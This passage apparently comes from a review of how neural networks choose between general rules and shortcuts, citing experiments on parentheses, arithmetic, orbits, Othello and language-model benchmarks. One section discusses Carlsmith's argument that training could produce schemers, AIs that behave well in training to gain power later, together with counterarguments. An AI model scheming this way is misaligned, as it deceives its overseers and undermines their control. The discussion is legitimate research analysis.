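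An LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba (a newer network that also reads symbols in order) reached almost the same test loss, between 0.274 and 0.277. On the unfamiliar prompts, the LSTM produced an even number of a's 86 percent of the time, Mamba 59 percent and the Transformer 45 percent, where chance is 50 percent. The Transformer's results had a standard deviation of 46 points across five seeds. The networks also differed on ordinary prompts (LSTM 93 percent, Mamba 63 percent, Transformer 39 percent), so even on the training distribution, networks with similar losses behaved differently.

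Mészáros and colleagues also ask what a rational learner should do with such a prompt. They propose a prior over programs, similar to Solomonoff's, under which the learner extends the simplest rules that fit its training data. This prior determines an answer where the training data does not, but networks may not behave as a rational learner should.

### Shortcuts that use irrelevant context

The error bound for short rules has the same limitation, because the error rate in Yang and colleagues' proof is the chance of a mistake on an input from the training distribution. That chance is zero for EQUAL-COUNT.

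In their example of 0s followed by equally many 1s, the shortcut is a list that grows with the training strings, but in another of their examples the shortcut doesn't grow. The task is to recognize a ring of connected points in which two marked points lie exactly opposite each other. In training, every negative example consists of two separate rings with one marked point in each. Checking whether a path connects the marked points gives the right answer on every training example and is simpler than measuring distances around the ring. However, this check wrongly accepts a single ring whose marked points are neighbors.

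Their main subject is language models that solve problems in steps. In the usual method, chain of thought, the model writes all its intermediate steps into one text and can read all of it. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes only the answer back. To evaluate `add(square(double(2)),1)` with arithmetic modulo 10, it computes 4, then 6, then 7. During the final addition, its context contains the 6 but not the work that produced it.

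Yang and colleagues prove that a shortcut in the full text has to depend on irrelevant context. Let Π(x) be the part of the text x that belongs to the current subproblem, and suppose the correct next symbol depends only on Π(x). Let g be the shortest rule that reads only this part and fits the training data. If a rule f reads the full text, fits the training data and is shorter than g, then f must sometimes change its answer when the irrelevant text is removed:

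1. Suppose f gave the same answer to every training text x as to its relevant part Π(x) alone.
2. Since f is right on every x, it would then be right on every Π(x) as well. It would therefore be a rule that fits the data while reading only the relevant part.
3. But f is shorter than g, which is the shortest such rule, so this is impossible.

Therefore, f gets at least one subproblem right inside a training text but wrong when it stands alone, as it never did in training. If the training data also contains every subproblem on its own, no rule can be shorter than g in this way. Yang and colleagues point out that the learner could still learn a rule that depends on context, for instance if two rules are equally short.

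The theorem does not establish whether a given task has such a shortcut or gradient descent would find it. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained two six-layer transformers on the same arithmetic expressions, one with the full text and one with isolated contexts. The training examples took at most 595 symbols to work out. The table gives the accuracy of the final answer on new expressions.

| Length relative to the training limit | Full context | Isolated context |
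|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| more than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The two networks are equally accurate on texts up to the maximum training length. At twice that length, the network with full context does little better than guessing among ten digits. This doesn't prove that it learned a shortcut, because it also has to read texts longer than any in training, while most of the isolated contexts keep their usual length. The network with isolated contexts loses accuracy mainly on the longest texts, where some of its contexts are also longer than in training.

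Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one dataset, a value returned by an inner step always equaled the final answer during training, but not in the test. With full context, accuracy fell from 100 to 7.0 percent, and the network gave the planted value 92.7 percent of the time. With isolated contexts, accuracy was 87.3 percent. In another dataset, the network could infer the answer from whether the answer's position in the text was even or odd, and the full-context network followed this cue in 90.3 percent of test cases. Across all six datasets, the full-context network followed the planted shortcut in 70 to 99 percent of cases.

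This is strong evidence that the networks learn such shortcuts when they can. It is weaker evidence that isolation is a remedy, because the researchers put every shortcut where the isolated network had no access to it.

### A bound that holds when the inputs change

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a guarantee for inputs from a new source, for an idealized Bayesian learner. The learner starts by treating every setting of a network's weights within some large box as equally likely. It predicts each label by averaging the predictions of all settings according to their probability, then raises the probability of those that predicted well.

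Choose any reference network w and any tolerance ε. For N inputs from any source, in any order, the expected number of bits the learner needs to encode the labels satisfies

learner's total cost ≤ C + N·ε + total cost of w

where C measures how rare networks like w are. It is −log<sub>2</sub> of the share of the box taken up by settings that behave like w, meaning that on every possible input, the log-probability they give to each label is within ε bits of the one w gives.

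The derivation takes three steps:

1. The learner's total cost is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the settings give to all N labels together, averaged over the box.
2. This average is at least as large as the part contributed by settings that behave like w. They fill a share 2<sup>−C</sup> of the box, and each gives the labels at least 2<sup>−Nε</sup> times the probability that w gives them.
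3. Taking −log<sub>2</sub> of this product gives the three terms of the bound.

None of these steps depends on where the inputs came from, so the bound also holds if the source changes halfway through. Suppose w predicts every label almost perfectly and the networks like it fill one part in 2<sup>1000</sup> of the box. If ε is small enough to ignore, the bound on the learner's total loss is about 1,000 bits, however many labels it has to predict.

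The bound can ignore the source because C counts only settings that match w on every possible input. The usual measure in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models such as neural networks, is less strict. It uses the share V(ε) of settings whose average error over the training distribution is less than ε. For small ε,

−log<sub>2</sub> V(ε) ≈ −λ·log<sub>2</sub> ε

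where λ is the learning coefficient. Each halving of the tolerance costs λ more bits, so a small λ means that many settings fit the training distribution well.

The learning coefficient depends on both the data and the network. With the parentheses data, V(ε) includes networks that compute either EQUAL-COUNT or NESTED, since neither makes an error in training. A weight that affects only the answer to strings like `)(()` can take any value without raising the average error. If the training distribution included such strings, that weight would affect the average error, and the learning coefficient could rise. C for a NESTED network accounts for these strings even though the training data excludes them.

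The definitions imply that C is at least as large as −log<sub>2</sub> V(ε), although Bushnaq guesses that it will tend to be smaller. If w gives the correct probabilities, any setting that stays within ε of it on every input also has an average error of at most ε. The stricter condition therefore can't leave more volume, and a smaller volume means more bits. Bushnaq notes that C may shrink if we exclude inputs that the learner will never encounter, such as images above a certain brightness. The guarantee is then tighter but covers only the remaining inputs.

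#### Total errors and first errors

The bound limits the total error of a learner that keeps updating, but not when the errors occur. Suppose a shortcut starts 300 bits ahead of the general rule under the prior, and both predict every label in the training distribution with 99 percent confidence. Because they predict equally well, the shortcut is still 300 bits ahead after a million examples from that distribution.

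Then the source changes, and the two rules disagree on every new input. The general rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and the shortcut gives it 0.01, so each example shifts the odds toward the general rule by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits. After 45 examples, the shortcut is still almost 2 bits ahead. The learner starts to prefer the general rule only after the 46th example, and it has answered all 46 wrong.

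This is consistent with the bound because the learner loses about 300 bits in total, but it loses nearly all of them immediately after the change. Averaged over a million later examples, 46 errors are negligible, but the low average matters little if the first error causes serious harm. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does worse because it does not learn from its errors. If it computes the shortcut, it will keep making errors through all million examples.

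The bound is also hard to apply to real networks, because gradient descent only resembles Bayesian learning and Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C in practice. Bushnaq also asks whether volume in parameter space works like program length. A program can simulate a network, so a learner that searches over programs should do almost as well as one that searches over networks. The reverse probably fails for many architectures, since some cannot run arbitrary programs.

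### Predicting answers on unseen inputs

A simplicity measure defined over all possible inputs predicts what a network will do off-distribution if training favors functions that are simple by that measure. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) propose polynomial degree as this measure. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so any function of the bits is a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Among the many functions that fit the training inputs, the minimum-degree solution has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, with ties broken by the same sum at the next-highest degree, and so on.

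XOR is a simple example. In this notation it is the product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, which has degree 2. If both bits are never −1 at once in training, a function of degree 1 fits just as well:

| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
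| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | no |

Abbe and colleagues trained networks on this function and two others, each using only some of 15 input bits. A transformer in which every position can attend to every other learned functions that, averaged over ten runs, were very close to the minimum-degree solutions, with almost no weight on x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> in the XOR case. The researchers also proved that this happens in a very wide network where only the last layer is trained, and in some linear networks. Ordinary fully connected networks showed the same tendency more weakly.

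The tendency also helps explain why networks fail at parity on unfamiliar inputs. If each bit is 1 or −1, the parity of k bits is their product. When no training input has more than r bits equal to −1, some function of degree r or less fits them all. Abbe and colleagues prove that if the minimum-degree solution replaces parity, its squared test error is larger than the square of the binomial coefficient "k − 1 choose r". For 15 bits and r = 6, that is 3,003², or about 9 million, although the correct outputs are only 1 and −1.

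The same method, applied to strings of four parentheses, gives a rule that nobody intended. Write an open parenthesis as +1 and a close parenthesis as −1, with an output of 1 for true and 0 for false. Training can include 12 of the 16 strings. The minimum-degree solution is

¼(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>4</sub>)(x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>) − ½(x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>)

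which has degree 2.

| Strings | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | Minimum degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` and `()()` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The ten strings with unequal counts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `)(()` and `())(` (not in training) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| `))((` and `)()(` (not in training) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on the product of all four bits | 9/64 | 1/64 | 0 |

If we count outputs above ½ as true, this solution accepts `))((` and rejects `)(()`, so it matches neither NESTED nor EQUAL-COUNT. NESTED is the simpler of those two rules by this measure because it has less weight on the highest degree, but EQUAL-COUNT is simpler when written in Python. The one-layer transformers that Li and colleagues trained on longer strings followed EQUAL-COUNT or FIRST-SYMBOL.

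A learner that minimizes degree also has trouble with longer inputs. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization* (2024) treats short inputs as long ones whose extra positions always hold the same value. If a solution used one of those positions, replacing it with its constant value would lower the degree without changing any training output, so the minimum-degree solution ignores all the extra positions. It must fail on any task where the correct output for longer inputs depends on them.

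#### Programs that are short at every length

Transformers sometimes generalize to input positions that carried no information in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to decide whether 20 bits are all 1. Half the training inputs were all 1s, and the others had a single 0, always among the first 15 bits. The test inputs were built the same way, except that the 0 was always among the last five bits. The transformer classified every test input correctly. The minimum-degree solution ignores the last five bits, so it would have accepted every test input and been right only half the time.

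Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what a transformer can easily compute. Its attention can search the whole input for a 0 in one step, and limiting the search to the first 15 positions would add complexity. They report that the result does not hold for fully connected networks. Each position in their transformer could attend only to earlier ones, unlike in the transformer Abbe and colleagues used for the XOR experiment. Abbe and colleagues found that the preference for low degree can persist or fade under this restriction. The two results are therefore compatible and suggest that each architecture needs its own measure of simplicity.

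For transformers, Zhou and colleagues measure simplicity by program length in RASP-L, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can easily do. It has no loops and allows little arithmetic on positions. They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
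2. The solution is a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data is diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it but fails elsewhere.

The conjecture matched the experiments well. In one task, the network received two numbers and had to count from the first to the second. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. A network trained only on sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all. Networks also handled inputs longer than those in training when sorting numbers, finding the most frequent symbol, or copying a sequence without repeated symbols. Each of these tasks has a short RASP-L program.

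Addition and parity do not have a short program in their usual format. When the inputs were at least five symbols longer than in training, the networks did no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues then changed the format so that a short program would exist. For addition, they labeled the digit positions and had the network write the answer from the last digit to the first, so that each carry was available when needed. After training on numbers of more than 40 digits, most networks added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. Networks trained with the labels but the usual digit order failed on such carries. For parity, they had the network write a running tally in its output. After training on lengths up to 40, every network was perfect at length 50.

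This is good evidence that a suitable code can predict off-distribution behavior. But the third condition assumes that no shortcut exists. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program is probably intractable, so they cannot say in advance how diverse the data must be. They also designed RASP-L to leave out operations they expected to be hard for transformers, which makes its success somewhat less surprising. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) adds that a short program may still be hard to learn. A large transformer with random weights starts with many computations mixed together, and training can strengthen the right one only if that computation already improves the answers.

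### Predicting an AI's goals

Some researchers use simplicity to predict what goals an AI will have after training. In these arguments, goals correspond to rules, and the situations the AI encounters during training correspond to training inputs. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later.

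According to the simplicity argument for schemers, very many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, so training could produce an AI with a very simple one. An AI that is not a schemer needs a more specific goal, such as the one its designers reward, and that goal may take longer to describe. If both kinds of AI do equally well in training, a preference for simplicity would favor the schemer.

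If two AIs act identically in every training situation, no measure of their behavior in those situations can show that one is simpler. A claim that one is simpler must therefore be about their programs, their weights or their behavior elsewhere. Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simplicity". One is the length of the AI's algorithm when someone rewrites it in a language such as Python. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for that algorithm. In a third, which Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity", a simpler hypothesis is just a more probable one, so simplicity cannot explain why it is probable.

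Carlsmith prefers to measure a goal's simplicity by counting parameters, because a goal that uses fewer of them leaves more for other work that earns reward. But Carlsmith doubts that this advantage is large, and thinks the extra reasoning a schemer has to do probably outweighs the benefit of its simpler goal. Carlsmith also warns that the comparison may depend on the choice of programming language.

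Carlsmith gives an invented example in which schemer-like goals outnumber other goals by 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio. But this works only if the steps carry information about which goals are schemer-like. When a schemer and a non-schemer give the same outputs in training, the loss on those outputs doesn't distinguish them. The pressure against schemers would have to come from something else, such as the capacity they use for planning.

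Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject arguments that use simplicity to predict a network's goals. They object that "simplicity" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about which goals are simple to judge which are likely. They also doubt that a network contains a separate goal whose description length anyone could measure, since it may have only a collection of heuristics that people describe as a goal.

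They compare counting schemers to counting functions that overfit. The great majority of functions that fit a training set fail on new examples, yet a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems does generalize to others. This is a good objection to treating all functions as equally likely. It is less convincing as evidence about goals, because the example concerns generalization to held-out problems of the same kind, and EQUAL-COUNT passes that sort of test perfectly.

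A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that the objection applies only if all functions count equally. If shorter programs get more weight, a short procedure for addition outweighs a long lookup table, so the argument correctly predicts that the network will generalize. The defender can also point out that good behavior in training is no evidence for the intended goal over a rival that would produce the same behavior. Something else must determine which goal the network learns, and a preference for short programs is a reasonable candidate.

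This reply shows that good behavior in training is not enough. To predict a particular goal, however, the defender must also show which goal is shorter in the network's own code, and by how much. Nobody knows how to write an AI's possible goals in such a code. Even for two rules about parentheses, which one is simpler depends on whether we measure simplicity by Python code or by polynomial degree. For now, better evidence would come from situations where the rival goals lead to different actions, or from signs inside the network, like the attention heads that partly predicted which networks would follow NESTED.

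## How pretraining changes which rule is cheap

The length of a rule in a network's own code depends on what the network has already learned. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights that already compute many properties of text, so a rule that uses them takes little further learning and can be short even if it would be long for an untrained network.

A Python library has the same effect. Written from scratch, NESTED takes about 320 bits and EQUAL-COUNT takes 208. If the library already has a function that checks for proper nesting, NESTED becomes `nested(s)`, which takes 72 bits, 136 fewer than EQUAL-COUNT. If the library had `equal(s)` instead, the shortcut, EQUAL-COUNT, would take 64 bits, about 256 fewer than NESTED. So whether pretraining favors the general rule depends on which properties the network needed to predict its pretraining data.

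Learning cost, the measure of length that Marty and colleagues used, also works for a pretrained network. The network starts from its pretrained weights instead of random ones.

### Grammar or surface cues

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test in *Learning Which Features Matter*, using RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa networks from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

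They fine-tuned every network on 20 tasks, each of which paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has it, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, so finding an "-ing" somewhere in the sentence isn't enough. One surface feature is whether the sentence contains the word "the". In training, both features predicted every label. In the test sentences, the two features predicted different labels, so the network's answers showed which one it had used.

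When only one feature predicted the label, most networks learned it almost perfectly, even after little pretraining. Two of the four linguistic features were exceptions and needed about 100 million words of pretraining. But when a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label, the networks pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa used the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still used the surface feature much of the time.

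Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. The more pretraining a network had, the fewer counterexamples it needed before it switched to the linguistic rule. In a two-part code for 10,000 training sentences, encoding the labels with the surface rule takes about 110 extra bits if the rule is wrong on 0.1 percent of the sentences, about 300 at 0.3 percent and about 800 at 1 percent. A network that switches at one of these percentages should have a linguistic rule that is longer than the surface rule by roughly that many bits.

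| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples needed | Implied extra length of the linguistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% | more than 800 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 300 to 800 bits |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 110 to 300 bits |
| about 30 billion | close to none | close to zero |

The conversion assumes that fine-tuning trades the length of a rule against its errors as the two-part code does. It also averages over very different tasks. Most networks ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but had a strong bias toward checking whether a sentence was in title case. The public RoBERTa usually used grammar rather than the word "the", even when "the" predicted every label.

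Warstadt and colleagues conclude that networks learn to represent linguistic features long before they learn to prefer them. A simpler explanation may be that networks can learn these features, but the alternatives are much easier to learn. The tests with a single feature don't rule this out, because they show that a network can learn the feature from thousands of clear examples, but not how many of those examples it needed.

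### Predicting the choice from the cost of each feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues call a feature more extractable if its labels take fewer bits to encode. They counted the bits with prequential coding, which Voita and Titov had applied to networks' internal representations in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Lovering and colleagues expected a network to need fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was more extractable relative to the cue.

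The first experiments used small LSTMs with no pretraining. The inputs were lists of ten numbers, and the cue was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to learn. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which took 290 bits, counterexamples in 0.1 percent of the training data were enough to stop the network from using the cue. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, learning it took about 398,000 bits, more than guessing all 200,000 labels would take, because networks trained on the early examples overfitted. Here the LSTM kept using the cue even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

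They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. The correlation between this share and the relative extractability of the intended feature was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was more extractable than the cue, T5 learned it without counterexamples.

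BERT and T5 could also learn every intended feature when it was the only one available. An LSTM whose only pretraining was in its word vectors learned just 11 of the 20. This fits the idea that pretraining shortens such rules, although the LSTM also had a different architecture. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labels also rely more on features that are easier to extract.

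Lovering and colleagues point out that their correlations do not prove that extractability causes the choice. The city-map experiments come closer to proof, because supplying the true coordinates inside the network greatly improved generalization. Yang and Park also fine-tuned their networks with a penalty on changes to the internal representations. With the penalty, accuracy on ordinary fine-tuning examples ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the networks that learned the task best also tended to generalize best between the two groups of cities (correlation 0.67). Without it, a network that lacks a suitable representation can evidently still fit the task by building a new one, but the resulting rule often works only on inputs like those in fine-tuning.

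### From orbits to gravity

If pretraining stored a law of nature in a network's weights, the network should need few examples to learn any quantity that follows from the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict positions in the 17th century, by describing orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force,

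F = G·m<sub>1</sub>·m<sub>2</sub> / r²

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force for the planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1 percent of the positions. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of answers, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include the distance. For comparison, they also ran the search on answers from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. That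 search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The poor predictions could be due to missing information, because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer cannot infer that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including the force at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong. The poor predictions are therefore good evidence that pretraining did not make Newton's law easy to learn. The five different formulas are weaker evidence that the network uses a different law for each sample, because a formula search can also give different results when it fits random errors.

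Experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what pretraining stores. A transformer trained on 20 million games almost always predicted a legal move. Vafa and colleagues then gave every board position a random label, fine-tuned the transformer on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for matching boards and 0.62 for different ones. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining did not help on this test.

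Different boards were harder to tell apart when they allowed the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than when they did not (0.63). Predicting a legal move requires knowing only which moves are legal, so the pretraining task itself allows a shortcut. But pretraining made related rules much easier to learn. When the task was to decide which player had more pieces, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 percent. A partial representation of the board can therefore shorten many rules, even if the network does not treat the board as a whole. Vafa and colleagues describe what the networks learned as task-specific heuristics and compare these with the arithmetic heuristics in language models.

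#### Kepler's rule instead of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure on orbits partly to how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate symbol. Before training, the network represented neighboring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, and even after training, its representations reflected the intervals' order only roughly. Without precise distances, a network can't compute a force that depends on them.

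Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. When a network could use only two, which is all that Newton's laws require, a linear readout recovered the force from its activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, the readout recovered the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9), but it recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The networks given 100 positions had apparently learned Kepler's rule, fitting a curve to the whole path and continuing it.

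Kepler's rule was the better choice for the training task, since the networks given more past positions predicted the orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newton's law would generalize better than Kepler's rule where paths are no longer ellipses, for instance near a third heavy body.

Their results explain part of the failure but do not overturn the original finding. The star's mass was the same in all their simulations, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They also tested whether the force could be read from the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use it in a new task. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues did fine-tune networks to predict forces, with 25 examples per orbit. Adding a training objective about how each body's representation changes over time improved the results,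 but the benefit depended on how the network represented positions.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a larger study, compared five architectures under 25 test conditions and also found mixed results. Pretraining and increasing model size helped in some conditions but did not reliably make the models work in unfamiliar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and the strength of the force at 10 of its 450 positions. The models had to predict the force at the other 440, and most of their predictions were poor. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law but failed to detect that it applied. This small test is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

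### Shortcuts in current language models

The best current evidence on language models comes from deciding whether one sentence implies another, the task on which the copies of BERT differed so much. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight large language models sentence pairs with all the nouns removed, so "The doctor visited the lawyer" would become "The visited the". People cannot label many of these pairs. A model that still answers correctly must be using other cues, such as a "not" in the second sentence, which often marks a contradiction in MNLI.

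They compared MNLI with ANLI, which contains fewer such cues because its writers tried to fool strong models. The table shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained without nouns. For example, if guessing gives 33 percent accuracy, a model that falls from 90 to 70 percent keeps 65 percent of its advantage.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
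| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 38% |

Size made little difference between the two OLMo models, which trained on the same data. The larger one kept about as much of its advantage on MNLI as the smaller one. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was also the only one that did almost as well on ANLI as on MNLI. This might mean that reasoning reduces the use of cues, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested Grok on only 400 items per task, so chance could shift its MNLI figure by about 12 points in either direction. Grok also kept a larger share of its advantage on MNLI than Mistral Large 3, which answered without reasoning.

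Some of the lost accuracy was unrelated to shortcuts. On MNLI pairs without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent on ordinary pairs. Judged by its raw answers, it kept only 22 percent of its advantage. Correcting for its general preference for one answer raised this to 49 percent, the figure in the table. The scores needed for this correction were available for most of the models, but not for Mistral or Grok.

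Some of Grok's "errors" on ordinary pairs are probably also differences in how to apply the labels. Its answers matched the MNLI labels on 71.8 percent of complete pairs, compared with 87.8 percent for the much older RoBERTa, although Grok did far better on ANLI. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on MNLI, so it could learn the annotators' conventions.

#### Shortcuts or memorized answers

The models might also have recognized MNLI pairs from their pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of pretraining text for an earlier OLMo model. It contained the first sentence or passage for 72 percent of the items in ANLI's first round, but for only 21 percent of those in MNLI. If familiar text made models robust, they should have done better on ANLI than on MNLI. Across 80 comparisons, models lost about as much accuracy on average on items found in the collection as on items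 not found there.

They also built 368 items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some items imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style. When they instead removed function words, which include cues such as "not", the advantage reversed. Because the models could not have seen these items, memorization is an unlikely explanation.

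The experiment shows that current models can use these cues, but not that they rely on them when the whole sentence is available. A model that uses the full meaning of a complete pair might still guess from "not" when no other information is available. Wrong answers on complete pairs where the cue suggests a different answer from the correct one would be better evidence of reliance. Good performance without nouns doesn't always come from misleading cues. The models also did well on altered questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, because they could answer many of them using information they had already learned.

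#### Removing the hint

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a more direct test for models that write out their reasoning. It adds a hint to a problem and counts an answer as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. This excludes problems the model can solve without the hint and problems it gets wrong even with it. But a model's answers can vary between attempts, so a single pair of answers may differ by chance. Repeating each version several times would distinguish reliance on the hint from chance.

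Training a model to write out its steps doesn't guarantee that it uses them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models to compute (a − b) × c modulo 38 by first writing down the difference. The models relied less on this step when c was 0, 2 or 19, which limit the possible answers even before the difference is known. Skipping the step is harmless when c is 0, because the answer is always 0. When c is 19, the answer is 0 if the difference is even and 19 if it is odd, so a model that always answered 0 would be wrong about half the time.

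## Changes to the data or the learner that make the general rule win

If networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts are simpler, then changing which rules are simple for a network, or which rules fit the training data, should change the rule it learns. Pretraining changes which rules are simple, but it usually isn't designed to favor a particular one. Some researchers have changed the network, the search or the data to favor a particular rule, and their results test the explanation as well as the remedies.

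### A different activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU, the usual activation function, with curves fitted to each task. Each curve runs through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop then adjusts the curve to lower that network's validation loss. Every round starts from new random weights, so the curve has to work for many networks.

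They tested this on images that joined a digit to a photograph, with ten classes. In the training data, either half was enough to predict the label. They fitted one curve on a validation set where only the photographs predicted the label, and another on a set where only the digits did. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits and scored no better on the photographs than the 10 percent expected from guessing. Networks with the fitted curves shifted toward whichever half the curve favored. The shift was clearest when they also limited the size of each layer's weights.

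ReLU networks therefore rely on the digits because the digit rule suits ReLU, as the explanation predicts, and not because of gradient descent alone. But changing the activation function did not remove the shortcut, since the digit rule still fits the data and the loss does not penalize it. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photographs predict the label, and with longer training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple features.

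The method worked better on modular addition, which has no such competing shortcut. For addition modulo 27, the fitted curve resembled a sine wave, which suits an algorithm built from sines and cosines. Networks with this curve learned the task about ten times faster than ReLU networks, with almost no delay between fitting the training pairs and answering new ones correctly. Unlike ReLU networks, however, some of them later lost accuracy on new pairs. For ordinary image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended at a curve much like GeLU, a widely used smooth variant, and accuracy hardly changed. ReLU's bias seems to suit ordinary photographs, so replacing it is not a general remedy.

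### Networks that have to differ

Training several networks with different seeds does not help when one feature is much simpler than the rest, because they all use that feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many small classifiers together and penalized them for responding to the same parts of the input. They measured this with the input gradient, which lists how much a classifier's highest score changes when each number in its input changes. The loss is

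Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub> + λ · Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> ∇g<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>) · ∇g<sub>j</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>)

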